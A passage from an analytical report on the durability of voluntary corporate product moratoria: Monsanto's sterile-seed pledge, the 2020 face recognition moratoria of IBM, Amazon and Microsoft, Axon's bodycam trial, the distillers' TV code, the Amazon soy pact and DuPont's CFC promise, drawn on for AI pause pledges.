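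*Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), a report in the conservation journal *Oryx*, called the recommendation a moratorium, while RAFI (2000) regarded it as a failure to impose a ban. The recommendation was only advice, and the United States has never joined the convention. But it obstructed sales in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where nearly every government had joined and where Delta and Pine Land had said its main markets for sterile seed would be. India had already banned the technology in 1998, according to *Farmer-suicide in India*.

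In the United States, seed companies had less need of sterile seed. According to Delta and Pine Land's 2006 report, patent law already prohibited farmers from replanting seed with patented traits, and buyers had to accept a licence. Most farmers in the company's main American market bought cotton seed every year anyway, because machines must strip the fuzz from the seed before it can be treated and planted with modern equipment. For some other crops, companies sold hybrids, whose offspring do not reliably inherit the parents' qualities. Delta and Pine Land was also developing hybrid cotton for China and India. Sterile-seed systems also cost more and make the crop harder to propagate, according to *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming*, a scientific review.

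Contracts work only where a company can enforce them, so sterile seed would have been most valuable in countries with weak enforcement. In China, for example, ICAC saw the illegal transfer of modified cotton seed as a potential threat to companies' research investment. Most governments of countries with weak enforcement had also endorsed the moratorium. Together, contracts and the moratorium could explain much of sterile seed's absence from the market.

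*Transgene Bioconfinement*, a 2023 scientific review, attributes the failure to commercialise sterile seed partly to public opposition. Vandana Shiva, one of Monsanto's best-known critics in India, also credited public protest, according to *Farmer-suicide in India*. But public opposition also led to Monsanto's promise. If it also left sterile seed without a market, the seed could have stayed off the market without any promise. RAFI thought the corporate promises were harmful because they had lulled governments into thinking that the danger had passed.

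Another clue is that companies never bound by Monsanto's promise don't seem to have brought the basic patented design to market, though they should have been free to use it without a licence since the end of 2019. American patents generally last 20 years from the date of application, so the three that Delta and Pine Land shared with the government, granted in 1998 and 1999, should have expired by then.

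The promise probably did nothing to keep sterile seeds off the market before 2006, when nobody had a finished product, and only a little after June 2007, when Monsanto owned the technology. Its clearest effect was in the dispute of February 2006, when campaigners could hold Monsanto to a specific sentence and got an apology within a week. That episode would have made it more embarrassing for Monsanto to launch sterile cotton later, but there is no sign that the company was about to do so.

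### Why a cheap promise is weak evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all companies are steadfast and would usually keep a promise even at great cost, while the other half are opportunistic and would usually keep only a cheap one. If a promise is cheap, 99 per cent of steadfast companies and 95 per cent of opportunistic ones keep it. An observer who sees a company keep such a promise should raise the probability that it is steadfast from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent (99 ÷ (99 + 95)). If a promise is costly, 90 per cent of steadfast companies but only 20 per cent of opportunistic ones keep it, so seeing a company keep it should raise the probability to 82 per cent (90 ÷ (90 + 20)).

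Monsanto gave up little by making its promise, partly because it had no sterile seed to sell and could protect its traits by contract. Competition also put little pressure on the company to break the promise, because sterility benefits the seller and farmers have no reason to prefer seed they cannot replant. If a rival had started selling sterile seed, some farmers might have switched to Monsanto to avoid it. An AI developer that holds back a more capable model is closer to the position of Smith & Wesson, whose customers could buy another company's gun.

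The 2005 change of wording is more informative than the absence of sterile seed from the market. Keeping the promise cost Monsanto almost nothing, yet within six years the company was describing it more narrowly, perhaps without intending to. A company whose promise was expensive to keep would have a much stronger motive to narrow it.

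## What became of the face recognition moratoria of 2020?

Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to hold back some of their face recognition software. The software was already on sale, unlike the product Monsanto renounced, which it could not yet have sold. Protests had spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed black man.

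Police mostly use face recognition software to identify suspects from images. They submit an image, and the software compares the face with those in a database, often of mug shots, and returns the closest matches. If officers trust a wrong match, they may arrest an innocent person.

Amazon's moratorium was still in force in November 2026, and Microsoft kept its restriction when it rewrote its terms in 2025. Both have lasted far longer than the Smith & Wesson agreement. But Amazon's moratorium now covers less than the company first announced, and IBM has taken a contract to build a face-matching system for the British government. Police have also kept using face recognition from other suppliers.

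### Three promises in four days

IBM acted first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reproduces his letter. Krishna added that IBM opposed using any company's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. The exit applied to every kind of customer and had no end date, but it covered only "general purpose" software, which Krishna did not define.

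Many people understood IBM to have promised more than it had. According to The Verge's headline, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020), IBM would stop developing and researching the technology as well as selling it. But ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reports that IBM would continue to support existing clients.

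Two days after Krishna's letter, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition software. Amazon did not limit it to American police or to local forces. It exempted organisations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which use the software to find trafficking victims and missing children. The digital rights group Fight for the Future called the moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt" (Axios, *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology*, 2020).

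Microsoft followed on 11 June. Its president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell facial recognition software to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft did not supply any of those departments at the time, so it lost no existing police customers by making the promise.

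| Company | Who lost access | Who kept it | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | All new customers for "general purpose" software | Existing clients and, on a literal reading, buyers of custom-built systems | Nothing stated |
| Amazon | Police | Everyone else, including groups that look for missing children | The end of one year |
| Microsoft | US police departments | Everyone else, including police abroad | A national law grounded in human rights |

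### How Amazon's moratorium narrowed

Amazon could have resumed selling face recognition to police in June 2021 without breaking its pledge. Instead, it extended the moratorium indefinitely on 18 May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group. This is some evidence that Amazon meant what it said, although Computer Weekly noted that the company gave no explanation.

However, the wording soon became more specific. In 2020 Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". By 2022 it was telling shareholders that the moratorium applied to Rekognition's "face comparison feature", and to its use "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". It dated this version to June 2020, much as Monsanto had attributed the words "in food crops" to its 1999 promise. The original announcement was only two paragraphs long, so Amazon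 may have intended these limits all along, but readers could not have known about them.

The current terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, keep the same wording and let police departments use face comparison to find missing persons. Another clause sets rules for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. For instance, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public that it uses the software. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. AWS does not define "police department", but the most natural reading is that the moratorium covers local and state forces, while federal agencies may use the feature if they follow the rules.

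In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was in the "initiation" phase of a project with Rekognition. According to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, neither the department nor Amazon would clarify whether the FBI was using face recognition. Rekognition also analyses other things in images and video, so the project does not prove that Amazon broke its promise. The 2020 announcement appeared to rule out face comparison by FBI agents, but the later wording probably allows it.

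Amazon also has trouble knowing whether customers obey the moratorium. In August 2026 Christopher Gatlin, a St. Louis man, added AWS to his lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. Detectives had submitted a blurred image of a hooded, masked attacker to a regional face recognition system, which returned Gatlin among the possible matches. He spent about 17 months in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Gatlin alleges that the system used Rekognition. The attack took place in December 2020, so the search happened during the moratorium.

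AWS told Biometric Update that its terms forbid such a search (*Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*). But it does not look at customers' content without their agreement, so it did not know how the St. Louis police had used the software. Gatlin has yet to prove his claim. A former employee, Charles Forrest, separately alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to law enforcement in the United Kingdom. Amazon maintains that it has kept the moratorium (Biometric Update, *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*).

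A cloud company can learn a good deal about its customers without opening their files. In 2025 Microsoft investigated an Israeli military unit's alleged use of its services for mass surveillance by examining its own accounts, e-mails and other business records, and then switched off some of the services. Biometric Update's *Amazon's facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* contrasts this with Amazon's position. It relays a Guardian report that another Israeli military department told Amazon it planned a face recognition project, then uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for use with Rekognition. The police moratorium does not expressly cover armed forces, so this did not breach it. But Amazon evidently learns something about its customers' plans, and could probably do more to enforce the moratorium than wait for a lawsuit.

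### IBM's contracts with the British government

About two months after Krishna's letter, IBM signed a £7 million contract with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM would supply a platform for police to search several databases. It would look for matches using the existing Police National Database's algorithm, so IBM does not seem to have been selling its own face recognition.

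A larger contract is harder to reconcile with the letter. In 2023 IBM agreed to build the Home Office a biometric matching platform for £54.7 million. According to Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, the platform would offer face recognition to immigration and law enforcement officials. UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher* lists intended uses including visas, passports and border control, but also bail, police vetting and identifying victims. According to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023), the contract runs until 27 June 2028.

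Critics told the press that IBM had broken its promise. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear* explains that much of the dispute is about one-to-many matching, which searches a whole database for a face. A passport gate, by contrast, only checks a traveller against the photograph in their own passport. Some observers argued that any one-to-many matching violated the 2020 commitments, but Krishna's letter did not mention the technique. A system built for one government is arguably not "general purpose" software, and checking visa applicants is not obviously mass surveillance.

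IBM therefore probably kept to the literal terms of its product withdrawal while doing something many people thought it had given up. Unlike Amazon, it did not need to narrow its promise later, because the promise was qualified from the start. TechSpot reported that IBM's post containing the letter disappeared from the company's website in early 2022, apparently a few months before the deadline for bids on the larger contract. The timing looks suspicious, though companies often delete old posts, and web archives do not show why a post was removed.

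The IBM case is hard to use in estimating how long restraint lasts, because the answer depends on what IBM promised. If it promised to stay out of face recognition, the pledge lasted about three years. If it promised only to stop selling a general-purpose product, the British contracts are not evidence that the pledge has ended.

### Microsoft and the law that never came

Of the three companies, Microsoft has stayed closest to its original promise. In May 2024 it changed its terms to forbid face recognition by or for American police on its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The first version of the new terms accidentally omitted the words "for facial recognition purposes" and so barred police from using the service at all, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*. Microsoft corrected the error within days.

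In 2025 Microsoft combined its separate codes of conduct for AI services into one. The April version prohibits face recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". This makes explicit that the rule does not cover federal agencies, which Smith had not mentioned. But the code goes beyond his promise by barring police worldwide from using live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in public. Microsoft had already refused a California police department's request for such a system, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

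Microsoft also screens customers in advance. Anyone who wants its face recognition software must apply and describe the intended use, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The company can therefore refuse a police department before giving it access, although a customer could still lie.

The code sets no end date for the police rule and does not mention the national law that was supposed to end it. In June 2020 such a law had seemed close. Congressional Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of face recognition (Michigan Public, 2020), and Amazon had chosen a one-year moratorium partly to give Congress time to act. Yet *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 a group of senators and representatives was still only reintroducing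 a bill on the subject. That bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology and put pressure on states to ban it too. Even if it passed, it might not be the kind of law Smith had in mind, since it would not set conditions under which Microsoft could sell to police.

A promise that ends only when a law passes can therefore last indefinitely, because legislatures often fail to act. Political deadlock has prolonged Microsoft's restraint, whereas a change of government removed the main party that could have enforced Smith & Wesson's agreement. Amazon's managers had to decide to renew their promise in 2021, but nobody at Microsoft has had to do so.

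The wording also leaves Microsoft some discretion. Its written statement, quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*, asked for a "strong" national law, and the company would presumably judge for itself whether a law was strong enough. It could also change its code without waiting for Congress, but so far it has had little reason to, because it had no American police customers to win back.

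Microsoft's moratorium began in June 2020 and was still in force in 2025, so its full length is unknown. Statisticians call such a case censored. If the narrower wording of Amazon's moratorium counts as the same promise, that case is also censored, at nearly six and a half years.

### Axon's trial in Edmonton

Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, had more at stake than Microsoft because police are its main customers. In 2019 it ruled out face recognition on its body cameras on the advice of its AI ethics board. The company said then that police use of the technology raised serious ethical concerns, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

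On 2 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of Axon cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers were to wear them that month, only in daylight. When an officer began an investigation and switched the camera on, it captured the faces of people within about four feet and sent them to a cloud service, which compared them with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The officer did not see the results, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

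The Edmonton Police Service said in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) that it wanted to find out whether the technology was feasible and to improve the safety of officers and the public. A senior officer, Kurt Martin, said the cameras would alert police to people wanted for serious crimes, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. He was presumably describing how they would work after the trial.

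The trial was due to finish at the end of December, but Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it in the present tense in April. Kate Robertson, a Citizen Lab researcher, said it was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

December 2025 is the best date for the end of Axon's restraint, after about six years. The company had kept face recognition off police cameras because of ethical concerns, but officers in the trial were now wearing cameras that scanned the faces of the public. Axon could still say that it has not begun to sell the product, because a trial is not a commercial launch.

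No rival seems to have pressured Axon by launching first. Motorola Solutions, which competes with Axon for police contracts, says that its cameras could also support face recognition but that it has chosen not to use the feature to identify people proactively, "at least for now", according to the news agency UNB. Competition may still have influenced Axon, because Motorola could change its mind. Microsoft's terms forbid this use of its services, but Axon evidently got its matching software from another company, which it would not name.

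### Did police use less face recognition?

Smith warned of this problem when he announced Microsoft's promise, saying that if responsible companies gave up the police market, less scrupulous ones would take it, according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*. He was arguing for legislation that Microsoft wanted, but his reasoning is sound. If a company supplies 5 per cent of the police departments that use face recognition, its withdrawal can reduce the number of users by at most 5 per cent. If four-fifths of those departments switch to another supplier, the reduction is 1 per cent.

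Microsoft did not sell face recognition to any American police departments. It was unclear how many police agencies had used Amazon's Rekognition before the moratorium, according to Khalili in *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*. Specialist firms also sell the technology to police. For example, three forces in Ontario use technology from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*.

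Police continued to use face recognition after 2020. In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation based on detailed records from 23 American police departments. It found that 15 of them had arrested at least one person after a software match without first obtaining independent evidence, according to Biometric Update. London police have credited face recognition with contributing to 1,300 arrests in two years, UNB reports.

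A police department can use face recognition without a supplier of its own. Milwaukee police sent pictures to other agencies and asked them to run the searches. According to *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026), the practice began before late 2022, but the department did not disclose it until April 2025.

These examples indicate that the moratoria did not deprive police of face recognition. Microsoft could keep its promise without causing any American department to give up the technology, because none was buying it from Microsoft. The examples do not show whether total use rose or fell. That would require comparing the number of searches, or of departments using the software, before and after June 2020. Even an increase would not prove that the moratoria had no effect, since use might have grown faster if Amazon had kept selling to police.

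Milwaukee's police stopped using face recognition only when they came under pressure themselves, rather than a vendor. On 5 February 2026 the city's Fire and Police Commission heard more than three hours of public testimony and discussed ordering the police chief to stop. The next day the department announced a moratorium on "any and all" use of the technology. Because the moratorium covered the department's own use, the police could not get round it by changing suppliers or borrowing another agency's software.

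## What ends corporate restraint, and what makes it last?

Smith & Wesson's agreement, the only promise so far that clearly cost a company a great deal, held for about 16 months. Other industries have held back for much longer. American distillers kept liquor advertisements off television for 48 years, and soy traders refused for nearly 20 years to buy beans from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Neither quite fits the definition of a corporate product moratorium, because the distillers gave up a way of advertising and the traders a source of supply.

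In 1975, the chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, if evidence showed that they were harmful. This promise is the closest older match to an AI pause pledge, because DuPont did not have to act until somebody established a danger.

### The distillers' code

American distillers stopped advertising on radio in 1936, soon after Prohibition ended. According to the policy magazine Regulation (1998), they did so to appease people who were angry that alcohol was legal again. Brewers and winemakers, who were less unpopular, made no such pledge. In 1948 the distillers extended their voluntary ban to television. Nobody seems to have documented the reasons, but a spokeswoman for their trade association told The Christian Science Monitor that they had seen television as "radio with pictures" (*Furor Brewing Over Seagram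 Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*).

The association's members sold about 90 per cent of the country's spirits, so a distiller that obeyed the code had little to fear from other distillers. Brewers were a greater threat, especially once Americans began to drink less liquor. Sales of spirits fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Their share of the alcohol market dropped from 44 to 29 per cent between 1970 and 1995, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 per cent. Regulation lists several reasons, including healthier habits and stricter drink-driving laws, so the lack of television advertising probably explains only part of the decline, though it was a part the distillers could do something about.

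In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, a leading distiller, set out in a 27-page memorandum how the company could abandon the code. They decided to start with cable channels and local stations, and to make no announcement. Seagram showed a commercial for Crown Royal whiskey during an equestrian event on cable in March 1996 and on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). The public reaction was mild. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reported that about 100 people called the company, with mixed opinions.

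President Clinton objected at once and urged Seagram to go back to the code. Seagram ignored him, even though he knew the family that ran the company and they were large donors to his party. He had little to threaten it with, because the Supreme Court had ruled in May 1996 against a Rhode Island law on the advertising of liquor prices, and after that ruling a general ban on broadcast liquor commercials would probably not have survived in court.

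Two competitors soon followed Seagram. On 7 November 1996, about eight months after the cable commercial, the association's policy board voted unanimously to repeal the code. The members had resented the brewers' freedom for years, and Seagram showed them that a company could break the code without losing customers.

After the distillers ended their voluntary ban, ABC, CBS, Fox and many cable channels announced that they would refuse liquor commercials. Broadcasters had reason to be careful, because brewers had spent $626 million on television in 1995 and a political row over liquor might have led to limits on all alcohol advertising. RCFP, a press freedom group, says the networks had observed the old arrangement along with the distillers. If so, the networks kept to it longer than the distillers did, since ending it would have put their existing income at risk.

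### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006 a Greenpeace investigation linked soy from illegally cleared parts of the Amazon to the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM, according to ABC News' *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation*. Foreign buyers and environmental groups pressed the traders, who agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared land. The cut-off date eventually became July 2008. Brazil's federal government later endorsed the pact, according to AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). The pact was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20 per cent of their land.

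Outsiders could check whether the traders kept their pledge. Monitors compared satellite images with the government's register of farms to find new clearings, and traders had to stop buying from any farm that broke the rules. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' lists of suppliers every year, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*. Nobody has comparable access to the customers of Amazon's face recognition service.

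Estimates of the pact's effect vary a good deal. According to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*, Greenpeace claimed that the share of new soy fields on cleared land had fallen from 30 per cent before the pact to 4 per cent by July 2025. Imaflora, a Brazilian conservation group, calculated that deforestation in the monitored municipalities fell by 69 per cent between 2009 and 2022. Soy growing in the Amazon more than quadrupled in those years, mostly on former cattle pasture.

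Both figures compare two dates, so they also include the effects of everything else that changed between them, such as how strictly the federal government protected the forest. They may also miss some clearing that soy caused indirectly, because ranchers who gave up pasture to soy farmers could have cleared forest elsewhere for their cattle. A study published in *Science* in July 2026 estimated the effect of the pact alone and found a smaller reduction in deforestation, of 35 per cent in high-risk areas in the pact's first decade, AP reported. One of the study's authors works for the conservation group WWF-Brazil, according to Valor International, so he may be inclined to favour the pact. Even so, 35 per cent is a substantial effect, and nobody has shown a comparable one for the seed or face recognition promises.

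Soy farmers complained for years that the traders were penalising them for something legal. In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, backed them with a law withdrawing tax incentives from companies in the pact. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The state grew about 51 million tonnes of soy in 2025, according to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025). That is roughly 30 per cent of the national harvest, so a large trader could not easily avoid the law by buying elsewhere. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws.

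On 5 January 2026 Abiove, the traders' association, announced that it was leaving the pact. Bunge, Cargill and the Brazilian company Amaggi joined it in giving up their commitments, according to Brasil de Fato (2026).

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also took action against the traders. The agriculture committee of the lower house of parliament, whose president was a cattle rancher, had complained that companies were acting as a cartel by agreeing on conditions for buying soy. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened proceedings against Abiove, another association and about 30 companies, and ordered the companies to suspend the pact or pay 250,000 reais a day. A federal court lifted the order within days, and a Supreme Court judge froze the whole case in November, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lefosse Advogados.

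The tax law looks like the main cause of the traders' exit. When they left, it had been in effect for four days and no antitrust order was in force. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* also calls the change in tax law a key factor. The antitrust case probably made leaving more attractive, since the traders could not be sure of winning it.

Later events support this view. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the pact was constitutional, and CADE permanently closed its case on 7 October. But the court also upheld the states' right to withdraw the tax incentives. Abiove welcomed the ruling and continued to refer to the pact in the past tense. The traders no longer faced an antitrust case, but they did not rejoin the pact, and doing so would still have meant paying more tax.

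### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy a very large number of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

DuPont was the world's largest producer of these gases, with more than half of American capacity. In an advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975, it said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of them endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a campaigning paper hostile to the company, reproduces the text. It also quotes a trade magazine from the following month in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone-depletion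 theory "a science fiction tale".

DuPont did not say what would count as reputable evidence or who would decide. It decided for itself for nearly 13 years, though others thought the evidence was good enough much earlier. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, published a report on the theory. Train (1976), then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), summarised it in *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* as confirming that the gases deplete ozone and that the extra radiation would cause more skin cancer. If his summary was right, the condition in DuPont's advertisement had been met within 15 months.

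DuPont replied that this was still a prediction. It had reason to be cautious, because the predictions kept changing. An Academy report that preceded the EPA's 1980 plans put the eventual loss of ozone at 16 per cent, but reports in 1982 and 1983 reduced the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. But DuPont also lobbied Congress for delay, warned of the damage to an $8 billion industry and in 1980 helped to found an association to resist further rules (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

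In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence in 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. That September the company changed its policy and called for an international agreement to limit emissions, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". But it did not stop production. It still saw no immediate hazard at current levels of emissions and pointed out that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone.

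Three senators challenged DuPont on 22 February 1988 to keep its promise of 1975. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise but denied that the evidence called for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 2.3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, probably because of CFCs. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production. It gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

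In its advertisement, DuPont had made its pledge conditional on reputable evidence of a hazard, but in practice it waited for measured damage. Only a conditional pledge can be narrowed in this way. DuPont never reduced what it had promised to do, but the pledge was worded so loosely that the company could raise the standard of proof without changing a word. Heckert later said that DuPont "didn't hesitate to act" once it had hard evidence. That fairly describes March 1988, but it leaves out the years when DuPont alone decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

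### Substitutes and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont's incentives had also changed by 1988. In the 1970s its scientists had identified several possible substitutes, all either toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s the company stopped funding this research because nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were available. Meanwhile, CFCs had become a poor business. American manufacturers had excess capacity after aerosol makers stopped buying, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales.

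Maxwell and Briscoe argue that an international ban was in DuPont's commercial interest. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. Refrigerator makers would accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of their costs, but they would switch only if governments banned the cheaper CFCs. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the decision. That could well be true, since the company had been planning for substitutes since 1986.

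Foreign competition also mattered. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market when the United States acted alone against CFC aerosols, while European companies kept selling. DuPont therefore supported a treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. That treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was signed in September 1987 and required production to be halved by 2000.

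When DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, it had known for six months that its main rivals would have to cut production. A manager at ICI, a British competitor, said it was already clear that CFCs would disappear eventually. DuPont's promise still went further than the treaty, which did not yet require a complete phase-out. The announcement helped persuade the treaty's members to add that requirement in 1990. The profits were less certain than the company had hoped, because electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying a substitute, and Congress taxed the windfall from CFCs.

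The commercial explanation accounts well for DuPont's willingness to stop, and the NASA panel's report accounts well for the timing of the announcement. It isn't clear that either would have been enough alone. In October 1991 DuPont moved the end of its CFC production up to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). The new date was about 21 years after the advertisement.

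### Why S.C. Johnson could act at once

A few days before DuPont's advertisement appeared, the household products company S.C. Johnson announced that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols. It had no better evidence than DuPont. Sam Johnson, the chief executive, said only that the company's own scientists thought the theory "may be possible". The company says the change took effect that day, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe it as an intention to phase the gases out.

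S.C. Johnson gave up some business when it stopped using CFCs. It left the aerosol market in countries where it had no alternative propellant and abandoned an antiperspirant business, according to the company's release for the anniversary of the decision, though the company has good reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Unlike DuPont, which made CFCs, S.C. Johnson bought them as an ingredient and could still sell most of its products without them because other propellants existed.

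S.C. Johnson then benefited commercially from moving early. Consumers were already worried about aerosols, other large brands copied the decision, and a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was soon at risk. The American product safety regulator (the CPSC) and two other agencies announced a timetable that required companies to stop filling aerosols with CFCs by 15 December 1978. S.C. Johnson's restraint was therefore unilateral for a few years at most before the law bound its American competitors too.

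### Seven causes, and exceptions to each

Smith & Wesson's customers boycotted it, which is the clearest case here of customers punishing a company for restraint. But customers may also favour restraint, as when they turned against CFC aerosols. Angry suppliers seem less dangerous than angry customers. Soy farmers resented the moratorium for most of its life, but ended it only once a state government backed them.

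The distillers' code is the best example of a rival's move ending restraint, because it ended within months of Seagram's first commercial. Amazon is a counter-example because it extended its moratorium in 2021 while other vendors were still selling face recognition to the police. The distillers had also kept their code for decades despite competition from brewers. A rival that never joined the agreement seems to weaken restraint slowly, by taking sales, while a member that leaves also shows the others that leaving is safe.

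There is weaker evidence that a new owner or chief executive ends corporate restraint. The sale of Smith & Wesson comes closest, but the agreement was already failing and the sale did not cancel it. Monsanto kept its promise on sterile seed through a merger and a spin-off, and in 1988 a later chairman of DuPont reaffirmed the pledge the company had advertised in 1975. New managers inherit their predecessors' incentives along with their promises, so a change of management probably rarely matters by itself.

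Smith & Wesson also lost its political sponsor when the Clinton administration left office. The soy moratorium survived a similar loss, lasting throughout the 2019 to 2022 presidency of Jair Bolsonaro, who was widely criticised for weakening environmental protection in Brazil. The soy traders may have needed a sponsor less because they had joined to satisfy foreign buyers, who remained. A sponsor's support is not always enough either, since the distillers repealed their code while the president was publicly asking them to keep it.

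The moratorium could not survive a government that made companies lose money for taking part. This is the only case here of a government pressing companies to drop their restraint, so the closest counter-examples come from the same history. The pact survived CADE's order of August 2025 because the courts suspended the order. It also survived the year or so between the passage of the Mato Grosso law and the date when the tax incentives would disappear, but the traders left when staying would have started to cost them money.

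Law can end voluntary restraint in a better way, by making it compulsory. The United States did this with CFC aerosols in 1978. Microsoft is the counter-example, because the law that was supposed to end its restraint was never passed.

Narrowing is harder to date than the other causes because the company keeps saying that it has kept its word. Amazon's moratorium is the clearest example. Monsanto is a partial counter-example, since it apologised for its narrower wording once campaigners quoted the original sentence. DuPont's critics could also quote an original sentence, but it helped them much less because the dispute was about evidence.

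### What the lasting cases have in common

Four conditions tend to accompany long restraint: the company gives up little, its rivals are bound too, outsiders can check what it does, and law eventually follows. The table leaves out IBM, whose promise is too ambiguous to assign dates to, and DuPont, which practiced no restraint for most of the period.

| Restraint | Cost to the company | Rivals bound? | Outside monitoring | Did law follow? | Outcome |
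|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith & Wesson | High after the boycott | No | On paper only | No | Lapsed after about 16 months |
| Axon | Unclear | No, but none launched first | None | No | About 6 years |
| Amazon | Unclear, probably low | No | None | No | Still in force, but narrower |
| Microsoft | Very low | No | None | No | Still in force in 2025 |
| Monsanto | Very low | No | Informal, by campaigners | Partly, through advice under a treaty | No known sale of sterile seed |
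| Distillers | Low, then rising | Other distillers, but not brewers | Informal, since anyone could see a commercial | No | 48 years on television |
| Soy traders | Modest until 2026 | Most of them | Satellites and yearly audits | State laws penalised it | Nearly 20 years |
| S.C. Johnson | Some lost markets | Not at first | None | Yes, in the United States | Became compulsory |

Low cost has the strongest support as an explanation for why restraint lasts. The most expensive agreement was the shortest, and the distillers and the soy traders both stopped holding back after it had become more expensive. S.C. Johnson is a partial exception, since it gave up whole markets and did not reverse its decision.

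The evidence for the other conditions is weaker. The two longest completed restraints are the two in which most direct competitors took part, which suggests that binding rivals helps restraint last. Monitoring probably made the soy moratorium more effective while it lasted, but it did not protect the traders from a tax law. Microsoft has kept its promise without an outside monitor.

Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Four conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and most of those combinations have no example. The table contains no company that faced a high cost from the start while its rivals were bound, so it cannot show whether Smith & Wesson would have kept its agreement if Glock and the others had signed.

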